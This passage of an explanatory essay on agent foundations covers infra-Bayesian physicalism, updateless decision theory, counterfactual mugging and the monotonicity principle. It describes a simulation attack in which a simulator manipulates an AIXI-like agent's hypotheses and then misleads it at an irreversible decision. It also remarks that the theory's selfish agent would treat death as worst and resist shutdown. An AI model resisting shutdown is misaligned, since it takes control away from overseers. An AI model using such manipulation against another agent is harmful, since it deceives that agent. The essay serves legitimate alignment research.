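*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) explains how an attacker could exploit an agent like AIXI. To predict such an agent's observations, a hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and a "bridge rule", which specifies where in the universe the agent's camera is and how to turn physical states into pixels. Bridge rules can be long. Suppose an agent called Mu, in another universe, simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa and puts the results somewhere that is easy to describe. The hypothesis that Kappa is in Mu's simulation then needs a shorter bridge rule. If this made the whole hypothesis 40 bits shorter than the true one, Kappa would consider it about a trillion times more probable. Mu could keep the simulation accurate until Kappa faced an irreversible decision, and only then make it differ from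 our world.

These numbers are only illustrative. If Mu divided its efforts among 1,000 possible targets, picking out Kappa would take about 10 more bits, and the odds would fall to about a billion to one. If our universe had a much shorter description than Mu's, Mu might have no advantage.

One reply to Christiano's argument is that an agent like AIXI will recover from a bad hypothesis after a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel consider this too optimistic, because rare mistakes can be important and Mu would choose when its predictions failed. Another reply is that no real system could run programs containing whole civilisations. This makes the argument a poor forecast for systems that rely on much simpler models, but an advanced agent might reason about simulators without running their universes.

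Two further replies concern the simulators' motives. The first is that Kappa has to predict in some detail what Mu wants, or it won't know which action to take. The second is that the incentives cancel out if Kappa considers it equally likely that another simulator will reward the opposite action by the same amount, though this requires a rather exact balance.

A world-based utility helps only if the probability of a simulation isn't overwhelming. For an agent that gives it probability p, the payment has to exceed

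1,000 × (1 − p) / p

With p at 0.9, this is about 111 plants. At odds of a trillion to one, it is a billionth of a plant.

A world-based agent may also be vulnerable to an attack that requires no payment. If each hypothesis includes a map from its physical states to the things the agent values, that map is a kind of bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an attacker could arrange the microscopic details of its own universe to encode a picture of the target's universe, described in terms of what the target values. The agent might then mistake patterns in Mu's computer for its plants.

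### Utilities over the histories of programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a way for an agent to make decisions without first working out where it is. His theory later became known as updateless decision theory. The agent is a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, P, which runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y when given X, every part of P that calls S with input X receives Y. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of these calls it is.

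Its utility function applies to the execution histories of such programs, meaning everything that happens as they run. If the agent isn't sure which program describes our universe, it considers a list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on, with execution histories E₁, E₂ and so on. It then chooses the output Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

where P_Y is the probability of those histories if S returns Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory more formally. The designers have to specify the possible inputs and outputs, the possible execution histories of each program, and the utility function.

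This utility is world-based, because an execution history includes the plant behind the shed whether or not S receives information about it. One can still define a selfish utility that depends only on the inputs to S, but one must specify how to combine the inputs from different calls.

Dai's approach changes the simulation example if the agent's probability of 0.9 came from counting copies. Suppose a single universe runs S on the same input ten times, once outside and nine times in simulations. All ten calls return the same output, so choosing B secures 1,000 plants for certain. If the simulators grow 10 plants for each simulation that returns A, A secures 90, which is the same ratio as 9 to 100. But if they grow 10 plants in total, however many simulations they run, A secures 10. Running extra copies gives the simulators no extra influence unless they also grow more plants for each one.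 A short bridge rule also gives Mu no advantage, because Dai's programs don't need a rule for finding the agent's camera.

An agent of this kind may give up something it could keep, for the sake of a situation it knows it isn't in. In Dai's example, called counterfactual mugging, an AI starts with $100 and a fair coin lands heads or tails. If it lands heads, the AI is asked for its $100. If it lands tails, a predictor called Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an AI that pays has an expected balance of

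0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

and one that refuses has $100 in either case. An AI that first updates on seeing heads would compare $0 with $100 and refuse. Dai's agent pays, because it still gives weight to how the program runs when the coin lands tails. If Omega is right with the same probability whether the AI would pay or refuse, that probability has to be only slightly above one half (0.505) for paying to be better.

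Dai identified two open problems. The first is how the agent can estimate the results of computations it hasn't finished. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which he leaves unspecified. The second is how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. This is the problem of ontology again, since the program may describe particles without explicitly representing plants.

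Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory makes sense only if the agent can foresee every possible situation at the start, whereas an embedded agent has to be able to think of new ones. Planning a response to each possible observation is also much harder than choosing a single action. With two actions and ten possible observations, the agent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans to compare.

### Counting the computations a universe runs

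Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also doesn't use a bridge rule to locate the agent, but it explains what it means for a universe to run a program. Each hypothesis relates the physical state of the universe to the outputs of programs, and different hypotheses can describe that state in different terms. A procedure called the "bridge transform" then determines which computations the universe runs.

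Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state carries information about the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. Someone who knew the complete physical state could read the output from the lamp, so the universe runs the program. If the physical state would be the same no matter what the program output, the universe doesn't run it.

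The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the output to begin with. Any universe carries the information that 2 + 2 is 4, so the question of whether it runs that calculation has a trivial answer. Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of probability distributions, which can represent complete uncertainty about an output, and judge each policy by its worst expected loss within the set. (They use losses where other authors use utilities, so lower numbers are better.)

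The loss depends on which computations the universe runs and on their outputs. A selfish agent's loss depends on the runs of its own source code, since each run takes a history as input. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. Its loss then depends on whether the universe runs the computations that simulate diamonds in that theory. The agent can later adopt a better theory of physics and keep the same loss function, as long as it can still tell which of those computations the universe runs under the new theory.

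This approach addresses a flaw in AIXI-like agents, which the plant example illustrates. A hypothesis can include the rule "when every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" without becoming much longer, because a black picture has a short description. Such an agent would be quite unsure what happens to the plant when somebody throws a towel over the camera. A physicalist hypothesis would have to be much longer to include the same exception, because a covered camera is a complicated and unremarkable event in physical terms.

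In Kosoy and Appel's account, the agent counts a history as real only if the universe also ran the agent's program at each earlier step of that history. If somebody runs the robot's program with a false memory of having watered the plant, the agent ignores that run when it evaluates its policy. Kosoy and Appel add this condition because an agent can't learn from experience unless it can trust its own memory.

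They present the theory as a defense against attacks like Mu's, but they hadn't yet proved that it improves what an agent can learn. The theory also assumes that value belongs to computations rather than physical things. On that view, a sufficiently exact simulation of a garden is worth as much as the garden. The simulators in the earlier example could then reward the agent with simulated plants, which might take far fewer resources to provide.

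### Could a world be worse than nothing?

In the 2021 theory, running more computations can never make things worse, a rule that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its losses must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

If the red room is a torture chamber, the agent must still consider being there no worse than having no experiences. And if it is already in the green room, adding a copy of itself in the red room can't make things worse. So death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which would make it harder to get it to accept being shut down.

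The obvious objection is that people can imagine lives, and whole worlds, that they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an odd result and offer four possible answers. The first, which they find most plausible, is that people may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require it. This would explain why human preferences don't fit the theory, but an AI built on the theory still couldn't represent them.

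Another possibility is that the formalism is wrong. They mention a simple change that would remove the principle, but then describing the same universe in finer detail could alter the agent's conclusions. They expect this to interfere with learning.

They also suggest that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. Suppose that having no experiences has a loss of 1, the red room has a loss of 0.9 and the green room has a loss of 0. If the agent believes that apparent death has a 20% chance of leading to the green room, its expected loss from dying is 0.8, and it will prefer death to the red room. But this makes the preference depend on a belief in an afterlife, and someone sure that death was the end could still reasonably prefer it to endless torture.

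Finally, one could accept the principle and its consequences. Excluding some preferences would be a serious drawback, though, in a theory meant to represent whatever an agent values. The 2025 version drops the principle, which suggests that the problem was with the formalism rather than the preferences it excluded.
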